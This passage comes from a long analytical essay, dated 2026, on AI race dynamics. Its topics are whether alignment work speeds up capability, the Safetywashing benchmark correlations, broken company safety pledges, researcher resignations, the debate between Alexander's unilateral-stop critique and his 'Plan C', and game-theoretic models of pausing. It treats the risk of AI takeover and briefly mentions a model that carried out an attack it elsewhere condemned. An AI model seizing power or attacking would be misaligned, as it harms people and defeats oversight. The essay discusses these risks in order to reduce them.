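1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

The reply was that society could accept the risk once and be careful afterward, because superintelligence may be the only case in which speed and survival conflict so sharply.

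Delay would do far more harm if it became permanent. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that a pause now could become permanent. In this account, AI advances quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and progress will be hard to restart once they lose confidence. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear hard to understand, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. Grace compares the worry to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again, and thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny next to those of regulating it too little.

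Grace has the stronger argument about permanence. Even wolajacy says chips would keep improving after the investors left, so progress would slow but not end. But if superintelligence could have cured ageing, a fifty-year stop would be nearly as bad as a permanent one for most people alive today. Grace's answer is therefore most convincing to people who also care about future generations.

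## Whether alignment work helps keep the race going

Some critics think alignment work helps companies build stronger AI sooner. They therefore doubt that the research is harmless, which people choosing between it and a campaign to slow AI down usually assume. The critics describe three ways alignment work could speed companies up. Methods that make models obedient also make them easier to sell. Visible safety work can win a company recruits, investors and the trust of governments. And some of what companies call safety research may be ordinary progress in making models more capable.

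### Obedient models are easier to sell

Few customers would pay for a model that did not follow instructions. Training on human feedback, which safety researchers at OpenAI helped develop, turned programs that merely continued a text into chatbots that answer questions. More recently, new tests and monitoring allowed OpenAI to restore limited access to its long-running model.

These cases show that alignment work helps companies deploy models, but not how much it speeds up the race. A company with a model it couldn't sell would probably have paid someone to fix it anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) describe an argument that alignment has come to mean "business alignment", or fitting models to users' preferences about tasks such as completing code and summarising documents. They think nobody should trust this argument, or several other intuitive ones, without measurements.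 If the argument is right, companies have enough reason to fund this work without help from people who fear extinction, and a researcher who joins in adds little to either safety or the race.

Other safety measures reduce sales. In September 2026 OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop users' tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, instead advertised that its safeguards would intervene in medical and biological questions 85 percent less often, and that some users would see roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Those reductions could come from more accurate filters or from laxer ones. Either way, a company has a commercial reason to remove safeguards that annoy customers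 and to keep improving the obedience that customers want. The argument that safety work keeps the race going therefore applies much more strongly to obedience training than to filters or tests that delay a release.

### What a reputation for safety buys

An AI company's reputation for safety can attract people who then help make its models more capable. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to operate computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) attributes much of the company's appeal to a belief that its founders understood the risks of AI and would make sacrifices to avoid them. Zarkesh resigned after about two years, partly because of doubts that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

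Zarkesh thinks the same belief gradually changed the company's strategy. Employees who trust their company more than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and they can justify compromising on safety for that purpose without being cynical. In Zarkesh's account, which is one former employee's view, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and eventually came to see advancing it as desirable.

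Fortune (2026) makes the broader claim that Anthropic's safety policy and public warnings won over engineers, safety researchers, business customers and investors. That is plausible, but Anthropic also sells very good models, so it is hard to tell how many customers and investors chose it because of safety.

The evidence about governments is mixed. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said it was meant to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about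 it afterwards. He added that the government's only view inside the company would probably come from an evaluator the company had chosen. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and in a later post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he judged it not clearly better than passing nothing. Cimino replied that Anthropic wanted federal law to override state law only if the federal standard was very strong, and that the company would revise the text.

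The episode shows that a company known for safety can offer legislators a template for regulating it, but not that legislators treat the company more leniently as a result. Mowshowitz also writes that the government had, in practice, already taken down a model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and argued about it afterward.

### Safety scores that track general ability

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as safety advances. They tested how easily this could happen by comparing models' scores on safety tests with their general ability.

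They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores in a table, *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have the same average and spread. They then found the weighting of the tests, PC₁, that best separated the models from one another. Each model's capability score was its row multiplied by those weights:

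capability scoreᵢ = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the models' results. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −100 percent means the reverse order. They scored every safety test so that a higher score meant a safer model.

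| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what is morally right | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answering hard science questions, for research on supervising stronger AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Resisting attempts by people to get round its refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
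| Avoiding power-seeking in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −46.1% |
| Not giving way to a user's mistaken belief | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests largely measured ability, so a company could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model. They cite Google DeepMind, which had reported one part of a bias test as a safety result, although the test's creators included that part only for comparison. Scores on that part had a 76.8 percent correlation with general ability.

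In the other half of the results, however, more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone build a weapon, so a company could not improve those scores by scaling alone. The results also depended on the method of measurement. Ren and colleagues used two measures of how well models knew the limits of their own knowledge, and the correlation with accuracy was 95.5 percent for one and 20.1 percent for the other.

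The tests that tracked ability most closely often measured what a model knew rather than how it behaved. A model can score well on ETHICS and still act badly, just as Claude Mythos 5 often condemned the kind of attack it had carried out. So high scores on some well-known tests reveal little about the danger that worries people most. But the correlations show only that some tests do not separate progress in safety from progress in capability, not that safety research makes models more capable. The study also left out areas without established tests, including research on reading a model's inner workings.

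Those results come from 2024 models, and later experiments have used different designs. In August 2026, Anthropic's agents repaired faults by retraining the same small models, so greater scale cannot explain the gains. Scores on *TASTE*, the test of research judgement, did not simply follow general ability either. Neither experiment repeats the 2024 comparison across many models and tests, but both suggest that researchers can measure safety separately from ability when they design their experiments to do so. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety test report its correlation with ability.

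### What became of two promises

If visible commitments earn companies trust, it matters whether the companies keep them. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. It disbanded the team within a year, and critics say the team never received that share. In 2024 OpenAI told US senators that it was still upholding the commitment, but said the computing power was for "AI safety" work across the company and was never meant for one team alone.

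The original wording did not promise the computing power to one team either. But safety is a much wider category than aligning superintelligence, and ordinary work on making products safe could count towards it. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of what OpenAI had in July 2023, not a fifth of whatever it had later. If, for illustration, the company's computing power has tripled every year since, the promised amount was by July 2026 only

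0.2 / 3³ ≈ 0.007

of the total, or less than 1 percent. The four years end in July 2027, so on a literal reading OpenAI could still keep its word.

Anthropic was more open in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause. *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure* quotes its argument about "less careful actors". The argument is serious, but Anthropic also had rivals when it made the pledge. It could answer that it had hoped others would follow and they did not. Even so, the argument applies whenever a rival is close, so it will apply for as long as the race lasts. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group that has long criticised Anthropic for neglecting present harms, was harsher and said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

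Companies have weakened other limits too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models, but gradually reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026 and now seek defence partnerships.

All this is good evidence that companies weaken voluntary promises when keeping them becomes expensive. It only partly supports the charge about reputation. A company may gain trust from a promise and keep some of that trust after breaking it, but the record doesn't show how much faster AI has advanced as a result. The record is also weak evidence about the research itself, which can be sound even if the company's promises are unreliable.

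### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public attack on the company's reputation. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. It says the company uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

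Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, sets out three charges from CAIS's announcement: that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic's policy confirms the charge about pausing. The lobbying charge is harder to judge, because Cimino says the company wants a strong federal law, while Mowshowitz thinks the company's draft was too weak.

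The signatories include Nate Soares of MIRI, Geoffrey Irving, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement under the name "Beff Jezos". By 24 November there were more than 1,000 of them, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They disagree sharply about how fast AI should advance, so they probably did not all sign for the same reason. Their agreement shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it is not a judgement on alignment research. Irving, for example, co-founded an organisation that does such research. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, also co-wrote *Safetywashing*, so the statement and the study are not fully independent criticisms.

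The share sale raised more than $81 billion, a record, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic had dropped its strictest safety promise nine months earlier. Investors evidently did not need that promise, which is some evidence against the idea that continued investment depends on safety pledges.

Anthropic defended its record in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that a spokesperson claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to the company's testing for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. Both sides could be right. Mowshowitz, who admires some of what Anthropic does, writes that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment".

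### Sincere warnings can still feed a race

Alexander has strong evidence against the most cynical version of the charge, that companies invented the danger to promote their products or to get rivals banned. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said in an interview that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped to make them cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

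Several people have also given up a lot of money to repeat the warnings from outside. Alexander mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

Alexander's evidence refutes the claim of a plot, but it does not answer Zarkesh, who also thinks Amodei cares immensely about the world. If safety-minded people join because the leaders are sincere, that sincerity makes recruiting more effective. Amodei's own career shows that a sincere fear of an arms race may not keep someone out of one. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), argues that anyone who builds a dangerous technology because others would do it less safely has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He does not claim to know whether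 building it is right. By his standard, the companies' recent calls for a coordinated slowdown matter more than when their leaders began to worry.

Anthropic's defenders also say that a careful company improves its rivals. CA23 (2026) partly agrees in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calling the company's strategy deeply flawed but saying it has probably made some competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been. The Future of Life Institute's rankings do not settle the matter. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the summer of 2026 while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, although both had the same example to follow, and nobody can observe how they would have behaved without Anthropic. Anthropic's example can also weaken rivals' safety practices, since a rival that wants to loosen its own rules can now point out that the company best known for caution loosened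 its rules first.

Finally, safety work can be useful to a company without being a pretence. Lifts with safety catches made tall buildings practical, and the catches still saved lives although property developers profited from them. What matters is how the benefit compares with the time lost. Suppose the risk of takeover is 20 percent, a new alignment method removes a tenth of it, and two years of other alignment research would also remove a tenth. If the method makes AI so much more profitable that superintelligence arrives three months early, the risk is

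0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9^(−0.25/2) ≈ 0.182,

or 18.2 percent instead of 18. The method is still clearly worth having, and it would have to bring superintelligence forward by two years to cancel its own benefit. But these invented figures assume that the method works on systems capable of taking over. If it works only on weaker ones, it removes none of the risk of takeover, and any time it costs is a pure loss.

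## Whether to do alignment work inside the companies that are racing

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pre-training, the first stage of building a model, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he gave up his stake in the company by leaving two months before his equity would have vested. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also called on other employees to rethink their work.

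Evan Hubinger, the alignment lead at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed. In a public reply quoted in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), he said Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, while Hubinger's is to try to align them.

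New York Magazine later interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They had known about the risks when they joined, and some had joined because of them, according to the Chinese summary *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), from 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). They left in different years. Some feared losing control of the technology, some opposed military work, and some thought research on job losses and social change was better done outside the companies. According to the summary, the change since they joined was in their trust in the companies and their leaders. Their departures are therefore better evidence about the companies than about how dangerous AI is.

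Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days. Dario Amodei soon called for a coordinated slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. But the reasons Amodei gave were the Hugging Face break-in and the prospect of AI improving itself. Smith is not sure why this resignation got so much more attention than earlier ones, such as Geoffrey Hinton's from Google in 2023 and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic earlier in 2026. Quitting in public can clearly raise the alarm, but Coxon's success is weak evidence of what the next resignation would achieve.

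A commentary in Fortune (2026) complained that the post left people anxious and unsure what to do next. CTech reports that Coxon thinks preventing a global race may eventually require a temporary ban on improving models. An employee who resigns can argue for such a ban but cannot impose it, and the race may continue without them.

### Alexander's case against stopping alone

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) objects to "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), his name for a view he thinks has become too common among people who fear AI. On this view, a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if it expects its rivals to continue. Its employees should quit whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and even if they think their company is better than the others. A country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if China does not.

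Alexander prefers a global pause, hopefully lasting decades, during which people could work on alignment or on increasing human intelligence. He calls this Plan A. He thinks it offers the best chance of survival and wants people to work as hard as they can for it, but he also wants a fallback in case they fail.

That fallback is Plan C, in which the leading safety-minded companies would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest less careful company lasted. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research and then, just before that company overtook them, release a superintelligence they hoped was aligned. They would wait until the last moment to pause because they would want help from AI on the brink of superintelligence. Alexander calls this dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better plan for a world that cannot agree to pause in time.

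Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology for checking that countries comply. Plan C needs safety-minded companies to be far ahead, have strong alignment teams and be willing to use their lead for safety work. If such a company stops alone, it loses its lead, and if its safety-minded employees quit, it loses the people who would use that lead well. Alexander thinks SURA would sacrifice Plan C, the fallback, for at most a tiny increase in the chance of a global pause.

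The blogger Nicholas Decker makes a similar argument about money in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026). He argues that careful monitoring and delays are costly, so a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not affect his views. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so an immediate stop seems less urgent to him than to Coxon.

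*Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) adds that alignment researchers who refuse a job at an AI company will not slow it down, because it has no shortage of talented applicants, and the person who takes the job may not care about extinction. A researcher who does care could choose work that might apply to superintelligence, and could have more influence by resigning later than by never joining. Halberstadt advises people to announce, before they start, what would make them leave.

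If an equally skilled replacement is always available, a researcher adds only what the replacement would not have done. The case for joining therefore depends on being free enough to choose different research, or on being willing to quit. Shaya Zarkesh's account of Anthropic suggests that people become more willing to compromise once they trust their employer, so it makes sense for researchers to announce in advance what they would not accept. This case for joining doesn't apply to someone in Coxon's old job, whose work directly makes models more capable.

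### Whether the two plans conflict

In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Plan A may fail and that the fallback matters, and considers this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks most of the actions in question help both plans, though not equally. For example, the technology that lets two governments verify a treaty could also let two companies verify each other's pause. He thinks the world as a whole should prepare for both plans, but that not every person or group has to.

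He agrees that an extreme version of SURA could harm Plan C. He is less sure that one more resignation or one more call to stop would harm it, and he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C. He says anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue, and he regards stopping as the obvious first response.

Alexander's reason is that less careful people would build it anyway. Whether that is good enough depends partly on how much difference a careful company makes. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a global pause, which would give humanity a 90 percent chance of survival. Without one, suppose the chance of survival is 50 percent if a careful company stays in the race and 40 percent if it has stopped. If the company continues, the overall chance of survival is

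0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54.

If stopping raises the chance of a global pause by *d*, the overall chance becomes

(0.1 + *d*) × 0.9 + (0.9 − *d*) × 0.4,

which is an improvement only if *d* is more than 0.18. By stopping, one company would have to raise the chance of a global pause from 10 percent to more than 28.

Now suppose that alignment is nearly hopeless during a race, so that the chance of survival without a pause is 20 percent if the careful company stays and 18 percent if it stops. To be as good as staying, stopping then only has to raise the chance of a global pause from 10 to 12.5 percent. The figures are invented, but they show why people who are pessimistic about alignment tend to favour stopping. They leave out the time everyone loses if the careful company makes the race faster. In practice, estimates of how much a company's presence helps often come from its own employees.

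### A pause that can end

According to Irving, Alexander attacks a weak version of a unilateral pause and admits this far into the essay. In Irving's version, a company announces that it has stopped training frontier models and perhaps also running smaller capabilities experiments. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If other companies do not follow, it resumes training.

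The company would define pausing for itself, based on how its teams work, which is easier than first negotiating a definition that fits every company. It would also offer to adapt the definition as others joined.

A temporary pause does much less harm than a permanent stop if nobody joins it. In the first example, suppose a short pause that nobody joins reduces the chance of survival from 50 to 48 percent, rather than to 40 percent as a permanent stop would. The pause is then worth trying if it raises the chance of a global pause from 10 to a little over 14 percent. But a temporary pause might persuade fewer people than a permanent stop, because rivals who expect the company to resume could wait.

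Irving objects to asking companies to promise that they will pause if others do. Such a promise may seem easier to get, but he argues that companies would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions, which they rarely do. His own proposal, that a company stop first, postpones this difficulty, since the company would eventually have to judge whether its rivals had followed. But by then it would have stopped, which would give them something to respond to.

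Few prominent supporters of a halt ask for the purest version of SURA. Alexander made this point himself in an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. He quoted Yudkowsky's book, which says the goal is not for one country to "unilaterally cease AI research and fall behind". He also quoted David Krueger, a speaker at protests for a pause, who wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world.

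Alexander adapted Plans A and C from work by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that also supports stopping before a deal. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that the group wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the offer is serious. The group thinks development should resume only if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. This policy starts with a unilateral stop but includes a plan for continued racing, which Alexander says SURA lacks.

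### Whether Plan C is just racing to win

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the fallback itself. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, compares it with an American entrepreneur's openly nationalist argument for winning the AI race. Alexander argues more carefully and tries harder to do the right thing, but Buterin thinks the two arguments are "functionally" basically the same. In both, the speakers say that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the good ones, and that they should therefore build it first.

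Buterin bases his moral objection on Alexander's earlier writing. Alexander once distinguished between weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate, and weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin thinks Plan C goes against the ideals behind that distinction. Any company can believe that it is the responsible one and must stay ahead. If a Chinese developer and American companies reason this way about each other, both sides will race in good conscience.

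Plan C differs from an ordinary race in its later steps, because the leaders are supposed to stop and use their lead to work on alignment. They could also widen that lead by slowing less careful rivals instead of speeding up themselves. But the race comes first, and Buterin's complaint is strongest during that stage.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply on X. He repeated that he would most like governments to agree on a pause or, failing that, the careful companies to agree on one. He accepted that the companies might fail to agree, but denied that the better side should surrender when bargaining fails. He would not ask Ukraine's soldiers to desert on the grounds that war is evil, or ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and he stays on Twitter although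 he wishes nobody used it. He said none of these analogies was perfect.

Pace offers other examples. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. In another, a country races to stockpile enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction before a worse country can. Pace asks whether anyone should reward these citizens or this country for their good intentions. His last example is an AI safety company that starts building a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding than those at the company already building one.

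Pace's analogies reflect a danger that Alexander's mostly miss, which is that a misaligned superintelligence would be just as deadly if a careful company built it. Ukraine's army does not endanger the whole world by existing. However, the Mexican government could arrest both groups, so that analogy supports a government halt on all AI companies, which Alexander also wants. An Anthropic employee has no such power over OpenAI, so the doomsday company is closer to the employee's choice. Whether that comparison is fair depends on how likely careful people are to build the device without setting it off, which is the old disagreement about alignment.

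### How long the lead would have to be

Plan C works only if the careful companies have enough time to finish the alignment research. The time they need depends on how much research remains and how much AI can speed it up:

lead needed = research remaining / speed-up.

The table gives the lead for several combinations. The first row uses the 18 months that Anthropic's interpretability team has given itself for its new work to produce results, and the other amounts are illustrative.

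| Research remaining at today's pace | Lead if AI makes it 4 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 60 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 4.5 months | 1.8 months | 9 days |
| 5 years | 15 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| 20 years | 5 years | 2 years | 4 months |

AI might make the engineering 60 times faster, but the whole research programme would probably speed up less while models remain poor at judging which ideas are good and some experiments take days. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping. Supporters of Plan C can answer this objection if they accept a larger risk, and Alexander does present the plan as a fallback.

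Alexander's examples are a single company with a six-month lead and two companies with a joint lead of two months. CA23 says the current situation suggests Anthropic will have less than a month of lead time to use. It infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company will race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause for alignment research, and then build superintelligence. Anthropic would then gamble on a "pivotal act", a drastic action that stops others from building dangerous AI. So even if the research succeeds, the plan may depend on one company's AI taking an extraordinary amount of power. CA23 grants that few other plans for lasting safety are as fully laid out.

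The American lead over China is longer. In a comment on Abu Baker (2026), *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, StanislavKrym points out that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. An American model had first passed that score six months earlier, on 23 April. Abu Baker concludes that the leading American companies could safely pause for about a month if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google coordinated.

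These estimates are compatible because they concern different rivals. If Anthropic pauses alone, the first company to overtake it will probably be American. If OpenAI and Google join the pause, the three companies' lead could be several months, unless another American company is closer than the Chinese ones. An agreement between the leading companies may therefore be the most useful preparation for Plan C, since even a large technical advance by one of them might gain it only a few weeks.

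Release dates are also a rough measure, because outsiders don't know exactly what the companies have not released. A rival could also narrow the gap by stealing a model. StanislavKrym notes that in the *AI 2027* scenario, stealing an American system reduces China's lag from six months to two.

The companies' leaders would have to judge when to stop. If they stop too early, they will have weaker AI to help them and may use up their lead before it is most valuable. If they stop too late, they may already have built a system they cannot control. They would also have to guess when the next company will catch up, so they can release their own system just before it does. With a lead of one month, a two-week error in either judgement would use up half of it.

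Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead, which is already part of Plan C. But it could keep that promise without ever pausing if it decides that a three-week lead is not significant.

Its leaders may not be free to decide, either. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that if Sam Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, the company and Microsoft would oppose him and might replace him. Yudkowsky and Soares are suspicious of any plan that needs his agreement. A chief executive carrying out Plan C might face similar opposition, because the plan requires companies to hold back their most valuable system just as a rival is about to match it.

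### What outsiders could observe before the pause

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top" rather than Plan C. In this strategy, the company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses competition to spread them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this tactic but points out that a company can also set an example from second place. Unlike Plan C, then, setting an example doesn't justify racing for the lead.

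Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, but says that at other times it does not. Such sacrifices would be good evidence of caution, but a company that follows Plan C has a reason to avoid them, because it wants to save its lead for the end. It may therefore race just as hard as a company that wants only to win, and observers cannot tell from its speed which kind it is.

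Anthropic's latest steps are small. It has committed to try waiting 14 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if the company kept to this throughout the coming acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In his model, a six-week delay to one pre-training run puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. He also values the waiting period as practice in slowing down, because any company that intends to follow Plan C will need that practice.

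A company could show that it intends to pause without giving up much of its lead. It could say publicly what result would make it pause and who would decide. It could sign an agreement with the other leading companies on how each would check that the others had stopped. It could let outside evaluators see how much its AI has sped up its research, and set aside computing power for the alignment work it would do during the pause. A company that planned never to pause would have little reason to accept these limits.

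The leading companies have done some of this. Anthropic has written conditions for delay, but it decides for itself whether they are met. Amodei has called for a law that would place independent evaluators inside every frontier company. The heads of several companies have endorsed a coordinated slowdown, but that is much easier than committing to stop on conditions that someone else can check. Given the companies' conduct so far, Buterin is largely right that an outsider would struggle to tell Plan C from the status quo.

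Before joining, someone who accepts Alexander's argument could still ask the company to publish the conditions under which it would stop, and announce that they will resign if it meets those conditions and keeps going.

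## Whether AI development can be slowed, and at what cost

Alignment research may be the best protection available if nobody can slow the race to develop AI, but if governments can slow it, relying on alignment alone means accepting a risk that they could have reduced. A company that pauses by itself gains only the time its competitors need to catch up, so whether development can be slowed depends mostly on what governments could do, first at home and then together.

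### What restraint could look like

Carlsmith is more hopeful about regulation within one country than about restraint between countries, though fairly pessimistic about both. Under such regulation, a company would have to submit an argument that its next step was safe, and could not legally proceed until a neutral body agreed. He thinks these arguments should be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, which is far more detail than AI companies have to provide now. Companies could still compete and keep their trade secrets, and the regulator would not build AI itself.

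No neutral body has that kind of authority over countries, and Carlsmith doubts that anyone should create one with the powers of a world government. Countries would have to rely on treaties, inspections, export controls and, as a last resort, threats.

AI development could also be restrained in stages. Carlsmith would prefer something like a company's scaling policy, with a fresh decision at each level of capability. It would block dangerous work but allow harmless applications and alignment research, including research by AI. A plain ban is simpler, and he accepts that it might be worthwhile if further progress were dangerous enough. But he expects a ban lasting decades to be very hard to sustain, so people would need to make progress on alignment while it lasted. He therefore rejects the view that the AI safety community should give up technical work and campaign only for a ban.

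As Bostrom argues, even a perfectly run delay leads to more deaths. It also leaves the world exposed for longer to other disasters that safe superintelligence might prevent. Carlsmith puts the yearly death rate at 0.75 percent, and the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI at 0.1 percent. Even if superintelligence would end both dangers, he thinks another year of delay is worth it if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

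Suppose again that the risk starts at 20 percent and every two years of alignment research removes a tenth of what remains. The first year of delay then lowers the risk by about one point, and each later year by a little less. Someone who counts only the deaths of people now alive should stop waiting after about six years, when another year would lower the risk by less than 0.75 points, while someone who cares only about humanity's survival could wait more than forty. Carlsmith gives a lot of weight to future generations and thinks at least a few years would probably be worthwhile. He criticises supporters of a pause who would want one even at a risk of 1 percent or less without asking how fast the risk would fall, and those who would demand something like a formal proof of safety before development resumed.

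### Whether each side has to race

In September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent gave the usual objection to a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

One argument for racing to AGI treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe and dispute this argument in *Against racing to AGI*. They grant that racing might make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and argue that each side can influence what the other does.

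Carlsmith also thinks the prisoner's dilemma may be the wrong model. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. The table adds invented values of 0 for extinction, 1 for a surviving world led by your country, 0.4 for one led by the rival, and 0.7 for one in which neither dominates. If both race, each is equally likely to build it first.

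| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| You race | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | average of 0.50 and 0.16 = 0.33 |

If its rival races, a country does better by racing too. If the rival holds back, the country does better by also holding back, because racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice for a country that is more than about 57 percent confident its rival will do the same. Verification could therefore make each country more willing to hold back, as well as catching cheats. A government that announces that its rival will never stop makes a race more likely, because it lowers everyone's confidence that others will hold back.

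The model assumes that both governments believe the danger is real. Carlsmith points out that a government that didn't believe this would race regardless and wouldn't want an agreement. Persuading governments of the danger may therefore have to come before negotiating an agreement.

### What governments have done and what people propose

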